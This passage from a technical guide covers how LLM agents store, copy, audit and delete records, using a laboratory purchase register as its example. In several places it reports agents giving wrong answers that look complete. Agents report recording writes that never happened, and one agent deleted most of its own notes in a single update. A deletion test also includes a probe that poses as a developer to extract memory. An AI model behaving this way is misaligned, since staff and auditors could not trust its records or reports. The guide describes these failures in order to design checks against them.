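When a model includes a lot number in its answer, it generates the number again, token by token. Researchers think that models often copy by matching context. The model finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the source, then writes the token that comes next there. If that sequence occurs several times in the source, the model can continue from the wrong place.

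Experiments support this account. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of the same letter, either stopping too early or continuing far past the end of the run.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copied repetitive strings of two symbols and rewrote lists of simulated measurements as Python lists. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50 per cent. In another test, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some of the symbols at random. All three models copied less accurately when more of the blocks were left intact. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on copying didn't solve the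 problem.

These results are reassuring for a single lot number, which is short and rarely repetitive, but more worrying for a list. If someone asks for all 40 deliveries of acetone, most rows will have the same supplier, quantity and price, so the model could easily skip a row or write one twice. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns of the same problem when models copy tables of constants into programs. The program may still run with a constant missing or duplicated, so the error can go unnoticed.

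Very long values are also risky. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with values that expire or must stay the same to the last byte. A typical example is a signed download link, which stops working if a single character changes. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 77.8 per cent of its runs, but this score also reflects missed deadlines and other errors. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded on each of three tasks that depend on exact copying.

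| Model | Long access token | Very long web address | 8,192-byte address from earlier in the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No model in the study ever passed the task with the 8,192-byte address. All these models are now out of date, and three runs per task are too few for a precise error rate. But the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is a warning that an upgrade can make copying worse.

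Software around the model causes some of these errors. The benchmark deliberately reproduces common faults, such as tools that cut off long inputs and programs that rewrite special characters in web addresses. In one example, the signed part of an address is 256 characters long but the tool accepts only 200, so even a perfect copy would fail.

Telling the model what had gone wrong didn't help much. When GPT-5.1 retried 42 failed runs with a hint about the error, it passed 8, compared with 6 without the hint. Wang and colleagues recommend that the software store the exact value and give the model a short label for it, such as "url_1". The model writes the label in its tool call and the software replaces it with the stored value, so the model can't change the value by retyping it.

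### When the register has no answer

An agent should abstain when the register doesn't contain the answer, but similarity search does little to help it detect such cases. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that similarity search can only rank candidates, and can't check a whole collection to establish that something is absent. If the laboratory never bought lot 00418, the search still returns the most similar entries, and the model has to detect that none of them fits.

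Setting a minimum score doesn't solve this. In the example with character pairs, the entry for the wrong lot scored 0.53 and the longer entry for the right lot scored 0.41. Any minimum score low enough to accept the right entry would also accept the wrong one.

Leaving the decision to the model is also risky. Models still sometimes invent an answer when a document doesn't contain one, and they do so more often when the document is long. In a register, a guess is especially hard to spot because it usually has the right format. If the agent saves its guess at a missing price, later searches will return that guess as a record.

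An exact lookup makes missing entries much simpler to report. If the lookup runs but finds no entries, the harness can return "no record" without having the model write anything about the lot. It should report a failed database connection separately, because a search that didn't run is not evidence that the entry is missing.

The agent must also report only what the lookup shows. If it finds no entry for lot 00418, it should reply "No record of lot 00418 in the purchase register" rather than "we don't have lot 00418", because it may have failed to record a delivery. If the recall concerns a dangerous product, someone should also check the shelves.

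### Letting code write the exact parts of an answer

For a question about an exact value, the model can interpret the question and write the sentence, while ordinary software handles the value itself. For the recalled lot, this works as follows:

1. The model identifies what the person wants to know (the quantity bought) and the key (the supplier and lot 00417). The harness copies the lot number from the person's message, so that the model doesn't have to retype it.
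2. The harness converts the lot number to the standard form and looks it up. It retrieves every matching entry that is valid on the date in question.
3. If there are no matches, the harness replies that there is no record and shows the exact key it searched for.
4. If there is one match, the model writes a sentence with placeholders, such as "The laboratory bought `{quantity}` of lot `{lot}` on `{date}`", and the harness fills them in from the entry.
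5. If there are several matches, the harness prints them all as a table.
6. The harness adds each entry's identifier, the date of its last change and a link to the source document.

The person then reads that the laboratory bought 1,500 grams of lot 00417 on 12 February, according to entry 612, and can open the delivery note. If the agent looked up lot 00471 by mistake, that number appears in the reply, and an attentive reader can catch the error.

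This prevents the model from changing a digit or inventing an entry, but the model can still put a correct value in a misleading sentence. For example, it might write "The laboratory has `{quantity}` of lot `{lot}` left" when the entry records how much the laboratory bought. The laboratory can prevent this for common questions by writing the sentences in advance. For other questions, the harness can print the field name beside the value, as in "quantity delivered: 1,500 g".

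The procedure also answers fewer questions. Someone who asks about "the solvent we bought for the spring course" gives no key, so an exact lookup can't start. The harness can use a keyword or similarity search to suggest entries, have the person choose one, and then look up its value by key. However, the person may choose wrongly, or the suggestions may not include the right entry. The laboratory also has to decide in advance which fields the software can look up. If the register has no field for storage temperature, nobody can look it up by key, even if the temperature is on the delivery note.

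Filling in values by code is less useful when the answer depends on interpretation. Suppose a supplier accepts returns of unopened bottles within 14 days of delivery if the laboratory stored them below 25 °C, and someone asks whether the laboratory can return six bottles. Code can print the terms exactly and count the days since delivery, but the register doesn't record whether anyone has opened the bottles or how warm the storeroom was. The model can explain which conditions apply and ask about the missing facts, but its explanation might be wrong even if it quotes the terms correctly. The reply should therefore show the original terms separately from the model's interpretation, and if much money depends on the answer, a person should decide.

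## Dividing the work between fixed storage and the model

Letting code fill the exact values into an answer is one example of a broader division of labour. Ordinary code stores, orders and validates the records and does the arithmetic, while the model interprets documents and questions, proposes entries and explains results.

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested this division on access logs in which services gain, lose and regain permission to use a resource. After 256 events, a model had to decide whether a given service was allowed to act. Qwen2.5-14B correctly converted 35,743 of 35,744 lines into structured updates when shown one line at a time. When a fixed rule applied such updates and the model answered from the result, Qwen2.5-14B scored 80 per cent and phi-4 scored 84 per cent, compared with 58 and 59 per cent when the models had to apply the same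 updates to a table themselves. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

The models could read each event but lost track of the events' combined effect. When Qwen2.5-14B kept its own written ledger, it dropped items it judged inactive and never restored them. By the end, only 8 of 80 ledgers still mentioned the permission in question, though the ledgers had used only 171 of their 256 tokens.

Better models narrow the gap. A larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95 per cent when it read the whole 256-event log, about 4 points less than when code computed the state. At 1,024 events it scored 87 per cent from the log and 99 per cent from the computed state, which took about a twentieth of the tokens. Today's leading models would probably handle even longer logs. For a short log, the main advantages of code are therefore lower token use and certainty, but the gain in accuracy matters more for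 a long one, such as a purchase register with 5,000 entries.

### Who should do what

| Operation | Who does it | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assign an identifier | Code | A counter never repeats or skips a number |
| Put entries in order | Code | The order follows from dates and numbers |
| Add a sum | Code | The result is exact however long the list is |
| Check a date or unit | Code | A fixed rule settles it |
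| Find the quantity on a delivery note | The model points to it, and code copies it | Layouts vary, but the characters must not |
| Match a supplier's name | Code uses a list of known names, and the model suggests a match for a new one | A person can approve the match once, and code can reuse it |
| Decide which entries are relevant to a vague question | Model | No fixed rule covers every way of asking |
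| Decide whether a letter replaces a price | The model proposes, and a person confirms unclear cases | It depends on what the supplier meant |
| Explain why two figures differ | Model, with figures from code | The explanation is prose, but the figures must be exact |

Code isn't always safer than a model. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a memory system for coding agents that files lessons by software library, searching the text for the library's name. One of the researchers read 46 stored lessons and found 29 under the wrong library. In 28 of those, the library's name was also an ordinary English word. For example, a lesson containing "did not match" was filed under a library called match. A model would probably have recognized that the word didn't refer to the library. In the register, the same kind of rule could file a letter about a "standard delivery" under a supplier called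 Standard.

### Event sourcing

Engineers have a well-established way of building the code's half of this arrangement. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, describes it as capturing all changes to an application's state as a sequence of events. The system stores what happened and computes how things stand. For the register, it would work like this:

1. The model reads a document and proposes an event, such as the receipt of 500 grams of lot 00471.
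2. Code checks the event's fields and rejects it if, for example, the date is impossible or the unit is missing.
3. Code gives the event the next number, a time and a link to the source document, and adds it to the end of the log. After that, nobody edits or removes it.
4. A fixed function reads the events in order and computes the current state.
5. Code builds views from that state, such as a stock list or the summary that the model reads. Anyone can delete a view, because code can build it again.

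If $e_n$ is the $n$th event and $f$ is the function, the state $S_n$ is

$$S_0 = \varnothing, \qquad S_n = f(S_{n-1}, e_n).$$

This looks like Du's formula for an agent's memory, but here the log keeps every $e_n$, so if $f$ contains a bug, a programmer can fix it and recompute all the states.

The function must give the same result every time it reads the same log, so it can't use the current time, generate random numbers or call a model. If a step needs a model's judgement, such as whether "Müller Chem." is a known supplier, the system records the answer as an event, and the function reads it from the log.

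Suppose the laboratory also logs what its staff take from the shelf. The table shows five events and the stock that code computes after each.

| Event | Date | What happened | Stock of lot 00417 | Stock of lot 00471 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 February | Received 1.5 g of lot 00417 | 1.5 g | 0 g |
| 2 | 3 March | Used 200 g of lot 00417 | −198.5 g | 0 g |
| 3 | 4 March | Correction to event 1: the quantity is 1,500 g | 1,300 g | 0 g |
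| 4 | 11 May | Received 500 g of lot 00471 | 1,300 g | 500 g |
| 5 | 20 May | Used 300 g of lot 00417 | 1,000 g | 500 g |

Event 1 is wrong because the agent misread the German "1.500 g". Nothing looks odd until 3 March, when the stock becomes negative. Code should accept event 2 anyway, since someone really did take 200 grams, but it should alert a person to the impossible stock. That person opens the delivery note linked to event 1 and approves the correction. The function then adds the difference between the two quantities, $1{,}500 - 1.5 = 1{,}498.5$ grams, and the later figures come out right:

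$$1{,}500 - 200 - 300 = 1{,}000 \text{ g.}$$

When the manufacturer recalls lot 00417 in November, the laboratory knows that it bought 1,500 grams, that 1,000 should still be on the shelf, and which two events account for the other 500. It can also check what the register showed on 1 March by running the function on event 1 alone.

Replaying the log takes longer as the log grows, so *ChronoMem* (2026) also stores snapshots of an agent's whole memory, which let it restore an earlier version without replaying everything from the start. The register is small enough that it won't need snapshots for years.

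A log can also determine what the model reads. In *L3M* (2026), code computes the model's context from the log each time, so compaction shortens what the model reads but not the log. Only one process may add to the log, and if the system crashes partway through a step, the next pass repairs it.

### Three agents with a log underneath

Three systems from 2026 apply event sourcing to agents. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which treats the log as the agent itself and computes everything else from it. PROJECTMEM records the history of a programming project. ESAA-Conversational (dos Santos Filho, 2026) lets a developer switch between coding agents from different companies without losing context.

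| | ActiveGraph | PROJECTMEM | ESAA-Conversational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the log holds | Goals, rules, tool calls, model requests and replies, and results | Issues, attempted fixes, confirmed fixes, decisions and notes | The visible conversation word for word, plus decisions and tasks |
| What the model may write | New events, through routines that call the model | Events of the five types | Decisions and tasks |
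| What code computes | A graph of objects and their relations | A project summary, and warnings before the agent edits a file | A handover note, a state summary, and lists of decisions and tasks |
| Evidence | A demonstration with 671 events | 3,228 events from 27 of the researchers' own projects | 570 events from the system's own development |

ActiveGraph logs the most. It stores each model reply under a hash of the full request (a short code computed from the request's contents). During a replay, it reuses the stored reply instead of calling the model again. In a strict mode, it also reruns its routines and stops at the first event that differs from the log. In the demonstration, ActiveGraph researched three companies with 103 model calls, and every claim in the resulting memos links back to the request that produced it. The replies were recorded in advance, so the identical logs from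 repeated runs show that replay works, but not that the claims are right. Nakajima doesn't report a gain in accuracy.

PROJECTMEM is the best evidence of what happens when a model has to write the events. When an agent records a decision, it can name an older one that the new one replaces, and code then drops the older one from the summary. For three months, the tool's definition described this option but the agents' general instructions didn't mention it. Agents used it for only 9 of 390 decisions, 8 of them in a single session, and a user complained that the summaries had filled up with contradictory decisions. Malo and Qiu then added the option to the instructions. The agents used it unprompted in two scripted tests, but for only 4 of 119 decisions in the next 17 days of ordinary work. Nobody counted how many of these decisions reversed an earlier one, so we don't know how often the agents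 failed to use the option when they should have. Still, a laboratory shouldn't assume that its agent will file a correction just because a correction event exists. If a second price arrives for the same article, code can detect it and require the agent to state how the two prices are related.

A summary computed by code can still be long. In one of Malo and Qiu's projects, 101 standing decisions made the summary about 120,000 characters long, or roughly 30,000 tokens.

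ESAA-Conversational uses code to record each turn of the conversation, so recording doesn't depend on the model. Of its 570 events, 562 are such turns. But it records only visible text, not tool results. This would be a serious gap for the register, because the agent receives the text of a delivery note as a tool result.

The three reports show that the design works in practice, mostly for the people who built it. None measures how often a stored value is correct, so Guo and Guo's experiment is better evidence for dividing the work this way.

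### Databases and version-controlled files

An ordinary database can give a laboratory most of these benefits. It can enforce constraints, which are rules that every write must satisfy. For example, a quantity must be positive, a supplier must be on the list, and no two entries may have the same delivery note and line number. It can also set permissions, which restrict what each account can do. If the agent's account may add rows to a table of events but not change or delete them, the agent can't overwrite an old entry.

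The alternative is to rely on the model to write its own checks. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra write database commands for a university. The database enforced none of the university's rules, such as the limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 commands checked anything.

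When the prompt listed the rules, 40 of the 60 replies included a condition that made the database skip any write that would break a rule, without reporting an error. Another 15 raised an error, though some of these could still fail if two writers acted at the same moment. Four had no check, and one was empty. Kalumin and Deshpande judged the commands by reading them, not by running them. The silent condition is a problem for a register because the agent may report that it has recorded a delivery that the database never stored.

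Most databases can't directly enforce a constraint that spans several tables, such as a rule that the laboratory may not return more bottles than it received. A programmer has to write extra code inside the database to enforce it, and make sure the code works when several people write to the database at once.

Event sourcing is also sometimes more than a laboratory needs. arc42's *event sourcing*, a page in a guide to software quality, notes that a plain audit log takes less work if the history is kept only for compliance and the system never computes its state from it. The laboratory could instead keep a normal table of current entries and have the database copy every change into a history table.

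Files under version control suit text such as the agent's instructions or a supplier's terms, because Git shows which lines changed between versions. But Git doesn't check that a quantity is positive. PROJECTMEM keeps its log in a text file, and Malo and Qiu list the drawbacks: anyone can edit the file by hand, the software doesn't coordinate two programs that write at once, and a crash can leave half a line that a person has to repair. A database is the better choice for the entries themselves.

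### How much a log can guarantee

A log keeps wrong entries permanently, so the misread 1.5 grams stays in the register, and every view repeats the error until someone notices it. Event sourcing makes the error easier to repair, though it doesn't help the agent read delivery notes more accurately. The wrong quantity still has its source attached, one correction fixes every view, and the laboratory can list the decisions it made while the error stood. As with outdated prices, the agent should normally read the views rather than the raw log.

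Fixed fields are a more awkward problem because they exclude whatever nobody foresaw. Guo and Guo ran into this when they had a model write the code that applies updates. The code failed on permissions that a service had lost and regained, because the researchers' format for updates had a gap. After they fixed the format, a leading coding agent wrote a rule that agreed with the correct answers.

The register could similarly lack a field it needs if a supplier starts to deliver part of an order free of charge. Keeping the source documents lets the laboratory fix this by adding a field and having the agent go back through the old delivery notes. A free-text note on each event also helps, as long as no calculation depends on it. But changing the format takes work because the function must still handle events in the old one.

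Strict validation can also block correct entries. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) compared rules for accepting a model's changes to a set of interdependent values. The strictest rule accepted a change only if everything it depended on had also passed. The model GLM proposed 114 changes, none of which did any damage, but this rule blocked some correct ones, which raised the average error from 0.013 to 0.018. The harness should therefore queue rejected events for a person to review instead of discarding them.

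However strict the rules are, the model still decides what to submit, and it may submit nothing. In PROJECTMEM, an agent or a developer chose to write 94 per cent of events. The best solution is to have code, rather than the model, do the first step of recording, as ESAA-Conversational does. If the harness logs the arrival of every delivery note before the model reads it, code can list the notes that have no entries. This catches forgotten notes but not notes with wrong entries.

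Some systems also make the log tamper-evident, which means that a later change to it leaves a trace. Each event gets a hash that also covers the hash of the event before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\Vert\, e_n),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes event 1, its hash changes, and so do all the later ones. A person who controls the whole file could recompute the entire chain, so the laboratory has to keep a copy of the latest hash out of that person's reach, for example by emailing it to an auditor every evening.

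But the chain can't show that an entry was correct when it was made. It would prove that the register has contained 1.5 grams since 12 February, even though the delivery was 1,500 grams. The chain is worth having if the laboratory may need to convince a supplier or a regulator that it didn't alter its records afterwards. ESAA-Conversational leaves it out, so dos Santos Filho promises an operational history, not forensic proof. For a small laboratory, restricted permissions and regular backups are probably enough.

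### Erasing something from a permanent log

Suppose a supplier's sales representative, whose name and mobile number are on a delivery note, asks the laboratory to erase them. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, such as the organisation no longer needing the data. CMS, a law firm, notes an exception for data that the organisation must keep by law. The laboratory may therefore have to keep an invoice for some years, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping the mobile number in its agent's notes.

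The laboratory can't simply carry out such a request in a log that nobody may edit, and in a hash chain the removal would also look like tampering. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) deal with the same conflict in shared ledgers and strongly discourage storing personal data there as plain text. Parts of the guidelines don't cover a ledger that one organisation runs for itself, so they are more of an example than a rule for the laboratory.

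Finding what to delete is hard because people usually describe what they want forgotten and rarely know the entry's number. Islam and colleagues tested such requests and found that, of the systems they compared, only their own LEDGER connected the description to the stored facts. The others removed nothing because their delete functions needed an identifier.

### The Forgetting Residue Score

Even if the agent deletes the right message, copies can survive in its summaries. Ding and colleagues describe forgetting in agents as an edit to what a search returns, not an erasure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured what remains with their Forgetting Residue Score. They planted random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in users' conversations, let the memory system store them, and then deleted them. Afterwards, they asked the agent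 for the string, asked what it remembered about the user, and posed as a developer requesting a dump of the memory. The score is

$$\text{FRS}_{\text{worst}} = \max_t \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{AER}_t(M', c)\bigr],$$

where $M'$ is the memory after the deletion, $c$ is the planted string, and $\text{AER}_t$ is the rate at which the questions recover it from layer $t$, either the raw messages or the summaries. A score of zero means that no string came back from either.

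The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B on 50 conversation histories.

| What the system deleted | Memory of raw messages | Memory of key facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 79% | 21% |
| The raw text only | 0% | 21% |
| The raw text, followed by new summaries | 0% | 0% |
| The string from every layer | 0% | 0% |
| The string from every layer, with a "redacted" mark in its place | 0% | 0% |

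When the memory consisted of key facts, deleting the raw text had no effect. The score was 19 per cent with one-sentence summaries, and GPT-4o-mini scored 22 per cent with key facts. Every method that also dealt with the summaries reduced the score to zero.

The figure of about 20 per cent depends heavily on how the system writes its summaries. It is low because the summaries had already dropped most of the random strings. By contrast, in *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B copied 60 of 71 planted secrets, such as door codes, exactly into its summaries and facts. The 20 per cent figure also counts only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrase.

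Deleted information can also survive in pieces. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted a secret code but left its three parts in separate records, along with the public rule for combining them. Three small models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases. When the system removed or rebuilt everything with a recorded link to the deleted source, the models recovered nothing. The benchmark was designed so that every link was recorded, but a real agent's links are rarely complete.

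### Ways to make deletion possible

The simplest compromise is to keep personal data out of the log. The event for the delivery can refer to "contact 17", while the name and number are kept in a separate table. The laboratory can delete them from that table and still have an intact log and a correct stock count. The scanned delivery note also contains the name, so the laboratory has to black it out there or have a legal reason to keep it.

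If the log is tamper-evident, the chain can cover a hash of the personal data instead of the data itself. Someone could uncover a mobile number from an ordinary hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. The EDPB guidelines describe keyed hashes, which nobody can test this way without a secret key. The chain can still be verified after the laboratory deletes the number and the key. The guidelines caution that such measures offer protection but not a full guarantee.

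Another method is to encrypt each item and destroy its key when someone asks for erasure, which also makes the copies in old backups unreadable. But if each item simply has its own key, the summaries a model wrote from an item stay readable after its key is destroyed. Ameur and colleagues simulated a thief who steals all the files and the current keys after the deletion. The thief recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and 67 when each item had its own key. Their system, Linera, computes each summary's key from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote the summary. Destroying an item's key then makes every summary derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable. The thief recovered none of the secrets from Linera.

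This erases a lot of harmless material too. If a summary draws on $f$ sources and the system forgets a random share $p$ of all sources, the summary survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

When memories were summaries of whole sessions, deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories. When the model wrote from only four messages at a time, the loss was 3.8 per cent. Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored the quality of the agent's answers but required more model calls.

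If each purchase entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being deleted, a monthly overview that a model writes from 420 entries has only about a 1.5 per cent chance ($0.99^{420}$) of losing none of its sources. This hardly matters for a register, because the agent can rewrite the overview from the remaining entries. Notes that the agent wrote freely, such as its impressions of a supplier, need more care because no function can rebuild them. The harness should record everything the model had read when it wrote each note, so that it can find the notes a deletion affects.

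The laboratory should also test the procedure before anyone makes a request, because some software keeps copies in unexpected places. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. For systems that destroy keys, arc42 recommends a drill in which someone confirms that the data can't be recovered from the log, the snapshots or the views. The laboratory could run this drill on records for an invented sales representative.

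## Auditing the records and locating the fault

A log preserves wrong entries along with right ones, so the laboratory still has to find the errors. An audit does this by comparing the register with a separate source, such as a protected copy, a supplier's statement or the original delivery notes. When the agent gives a wrong answer, someone also has to work out whether it stored the wrong value, failed to find the right one, or found it and used it incorrectly.

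### Four checks, in order

1. **Compare every entry with a protected copy.** When the harness accepts an entry, it computes a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does. It saves the checksum and a copy of the entry where the agent can't write. At the audit, code recomputes all the checksums. If one has changed and the log contains no approved correction, something has silently overwritten the entry.
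2. **Reconcile totals with an outside source.** Code adds up the register by supplier and month and compares the results with the suppliers' statements. It also compares the recorded stock with a count of what is on the shelves.
3. **Sample entries against the original documents.** A person draws entries at random, opens the linked documents and compares every field. The person also draws delivery notes at random and looks for their entries, because a sample of entries can't include a delivery that the agent never recorded.
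4. **Ask planted questions with known answers.** A person takes the answers from the source documents and puts the questions to the agent as staff would.

For example, if the register listed the 12 bottles of acetone at the ethanol price, the order total would be €32.40 lower than on the supplier's statement. That is a difference of €2.70 for each of the 12 bottles, which suggests that the acetone price is wrong. But comparing totals wouldn't reveal a wrong lot number, and it could miss two wrong prices that cancel out.

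| Error | Checksums | Totals | Sample | Planted questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent changed an entry after storing it | Yes | If it affects a total | If the sample includes it | If a question covers it |
| The agent misread the document | No | If it affects a total | If the sample includes it | If a question covers it |
| The agent never recorded a delivery | No | Usually | Only in a sample of documents | If a question covers it |
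| A price is out of date | No | Perhaps, once the next invoice arrives | Only if the person also checks later letters | If a question covers it |
| The entry is right but the agent reports it wrongly | No | No | No | If a question covers it |

If the agent misread "1.500 g", meaning 1,500 grams, as 1.5 grams, the entry would pass the checksum every night because the protected copy would contain the same mistake. The entry would also match the supplier's statement if the price was recorded correctly. Counting the stock or checking the delivery note would reveal the error.

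The planted questions should cover a current price, an earlier price and a lot that the laboratory never bought. They should also include tasks, because Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a request depended on a stored value, such as drafting an email to "my gym", than when they were asked for the value directly. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, and agents asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them. The laboratory should run these tests on a copy of the memory, so that the agent doesn't store the test itself.

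### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a person checks 300 random entries and finds no errors. If a share $p$ of all entries were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The person found no errors in the sample of 300 entries, so the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. For any other sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of entries gives roughly the 95 per cent limit. Three errors in the 300 would have raised the limit to about 2.6 per cent.

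An error rate of 1 per cent in a register of 5,000 entries means 50 wrong entries, and one can be enough to do harm. *StateWise* (2026) compared an agent's work in 150 test cases when one memory record was correct, corrupted or missing. The corrupted record substantially impaired the agent's work and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed.

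Finding a few bad entries takes a much larger sample. If 5 of the 5,000 entries are wrong, a random sample of $n$ entries misses all of them with a probability of about

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{5{,}000}\right)^5.$$

A sample of 300 entries would include at least one of the five faulty entries only 27 per cent of the time. To reduce the chance of missing all five to 5 per cent, someone has to check about 2,250 entries. The table also shows how long the checking takes at two minutes per entry.

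| Wrong entries in the register | Sample for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one | Working time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | about 290 | 10 hours |
| 20 | about 690 | 23 hours |
| 5 | about 2,250 | 75 hours |
| 1 | 4,750 | 158 hours |

These figures assume that the person draws the entries at random and notices every error. Checking the first 300 entries in the register isn't a substitute for a random sample, because one bad edit may have damaged a group of entries further down.

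### What code should check every time

Code can compare 5,000 entries with a protected copy in seconds, so sampling would save almost nothing and could miss an overwritten entry. The same is true of any check that follows a fixed rule. Code should check all of the following at every audit:

- the checksum of every entry, and whether any identifier has disappeared
- whether every line of every delivery note has exactly one entry
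- every line total and every supplier's monthly total
- the format of every date, unit and identifier

People can then spend their time on errors that code can't recognise, such as a condition the agent left out when it first recorded a supplier's terms. They should check every entry where a mistake would be expensive or dangerous, and a random sample of the rest.

### Why the agent's own assurance is weak evidence

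The laboratory could also ask the agent whether the register is correct. But if the agent only rereads the register, a wrong entry will look right because the agent has nothing to compare it with.

In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers removed a figure from a stored record, leaving only the statement that warehouse positioning cuts lead time "by a significant amount". The system gave this as its answer. The model's review detected no error because the answer matched the record. A separate check detected the missing amount, and the system restored the figure from the original conversation.

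Models can also be bad at explaining a failure even when told that the answer is wrong. In 215 such cases, a model with 30 billion parameters read everything the memory system had done and picked the faulty stage. It picked the answering stage in 74 per cent of its first diagnoses. Excluding yes/no questions, repairs based on these diagnoses fixed 32 per cent of the failures, while answering again with step-by-step analysis fixed 31 per cent. An early version of *MemDoctor*'s method, which checked one stage at a time, fixed 60 per cent.

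### Four kinds of decline in AgingBench

An audit checks the register on a single day. To study how an agent's memory changes over a long deployment, Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench. The earlier figures on facts missing from agents' notes come from this benchmark. A program generates timelines of 50 to 200 sessions for six types of assistant, such as one that tracks a researcher's papers and one that tracks a person's budget and diet. It plants facts in ordinary conversations, along with similar ones that could confuse the agent. In one timeline, the user's library membership number is 46912, and 12 other people's numbers come up later.

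The researchers tested ten memory systems and six models in about 400 runs. The main timelines had 50 sessions. The user stated all the basic facts in the first eight, and the researchers asked about them at ten points from session 8 to session 50.

The program planted the facts, so it has a record of the right answer at every point, and fixed rules can score the answers without a model judge. The researchers checked the scoring and found that the rules had wrongly rejected 0.26 per cent of answers and wrongly accepted 0.04 per cent. When gpt-6-sol could read the whole history, it got 99.0 per cent of the questions right, so nearly all of them were answerable.

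AgingBench measures four kinds of decline:

- **Compression** is the share of planted facts that are no longer in memory at the end.
- **Interference** is the drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory, as similar facts accumulate.
- **Revision** is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a value other than the current one.
- **Maintenance** is the extra share of stored facts lost after an event such as a change of model.

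The table shows the first three as percentages, for GPT-6-luna and then for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Memory system | What it stores | Compression | Interference | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive RAG | The raw conversation | 0 / 0 | 37 / 29 | 54 / 56 |
| HippoRAG 2 | The conversation and a graph of entities | 0 / 0 | 27 / 20 | 59 / 52 |
| Self-managed | Notes that the model adds, rewrites and deletes | 9 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 4 |
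| Summarize | One summary, rewritten after every session | 56 / 60 | 21 / 24 | 13 / 35 |
| Consolidating | The latest session and a summary of older ones | 97 / 88 | 17 / 23 | 4 / 13 |
| A-Mem | A note for each turn, linked to related notes | 0 / 0 | 36 / 24 | 74 / 48 |
| MemoryOS | Conversation pages, summaries and a user profile | 0 / 0 | 22 / 22 | 85 / 81 |
| LightMem | Facts extracted from shortened turns | 1 / 0 | 23 / 26 | 52 / 61 |
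| SimpleMem | Extracted facts, with planned searches | 0 / 0 | 11 / 4 | 9 / 6 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts that it adds, updates or deletes | 8 / 24 | 18 / 27 | 35 / 22 |

Most systems that kept everything were bad at giving the current value, while the two that worked from summaries lost most of the facts. SimpleMem and the self-managed notes did fairly well on all three measures with these newer models. Even the best interference figure, 3 per cent, is high for a register that people use to order chemicals.

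The agent's replies often didn't show the decline. With Naive RAG, GPT-4o-mini rarely answered that it didn't know and increasingly gave another person's value instead. Some losses were also sudden, as in one run where GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 of its notes in a single update and kept 5. The lost facts included the user's favourite cosmetics brand, and the agent later named a roommate's favourite instead. Checking the notes' identifiers against a protected copy would have revealed the deletion immediately.

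Using a stronger model raised accuracy much more when the model read the full history directly than when it relied on a search. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini answered 8 per cent of the fact questions correctly at session 50, GPT-6-luna 94 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 97 per cent. With Naive RAG, the same models scored 58, 62 and 69 per cent, because even a strong model can't use a passage that the search doesn't return.

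Models also had trouble counting changes. In timelines of 200 sessions, GPT-6-luna read the full history and reported how many times a value had changed. Its count was right 92 per cent of the time when the value had 6 versions, but only 6 per cent of the time when it had 30. With 30 versions, it still gave the current value correctly 83 per cent of the time.

### When another model takes over the memory

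At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that wrote and reorganised the memory, but kept the model that answered the questions. To measure maintenance, they compared the facts still in memory at session 50 with those in a run without the change. A positive number in the table is the extra percentage of stored facts lost after the replacement, and a negative number means the system lost fewer.

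| Change of model | Self-managed | Summarize | Consolidating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6-luna | −21 | −3 | +7 |
| GPT-6-luna to GPT-4o-mini | +18 | +24 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | +22 | +64 |
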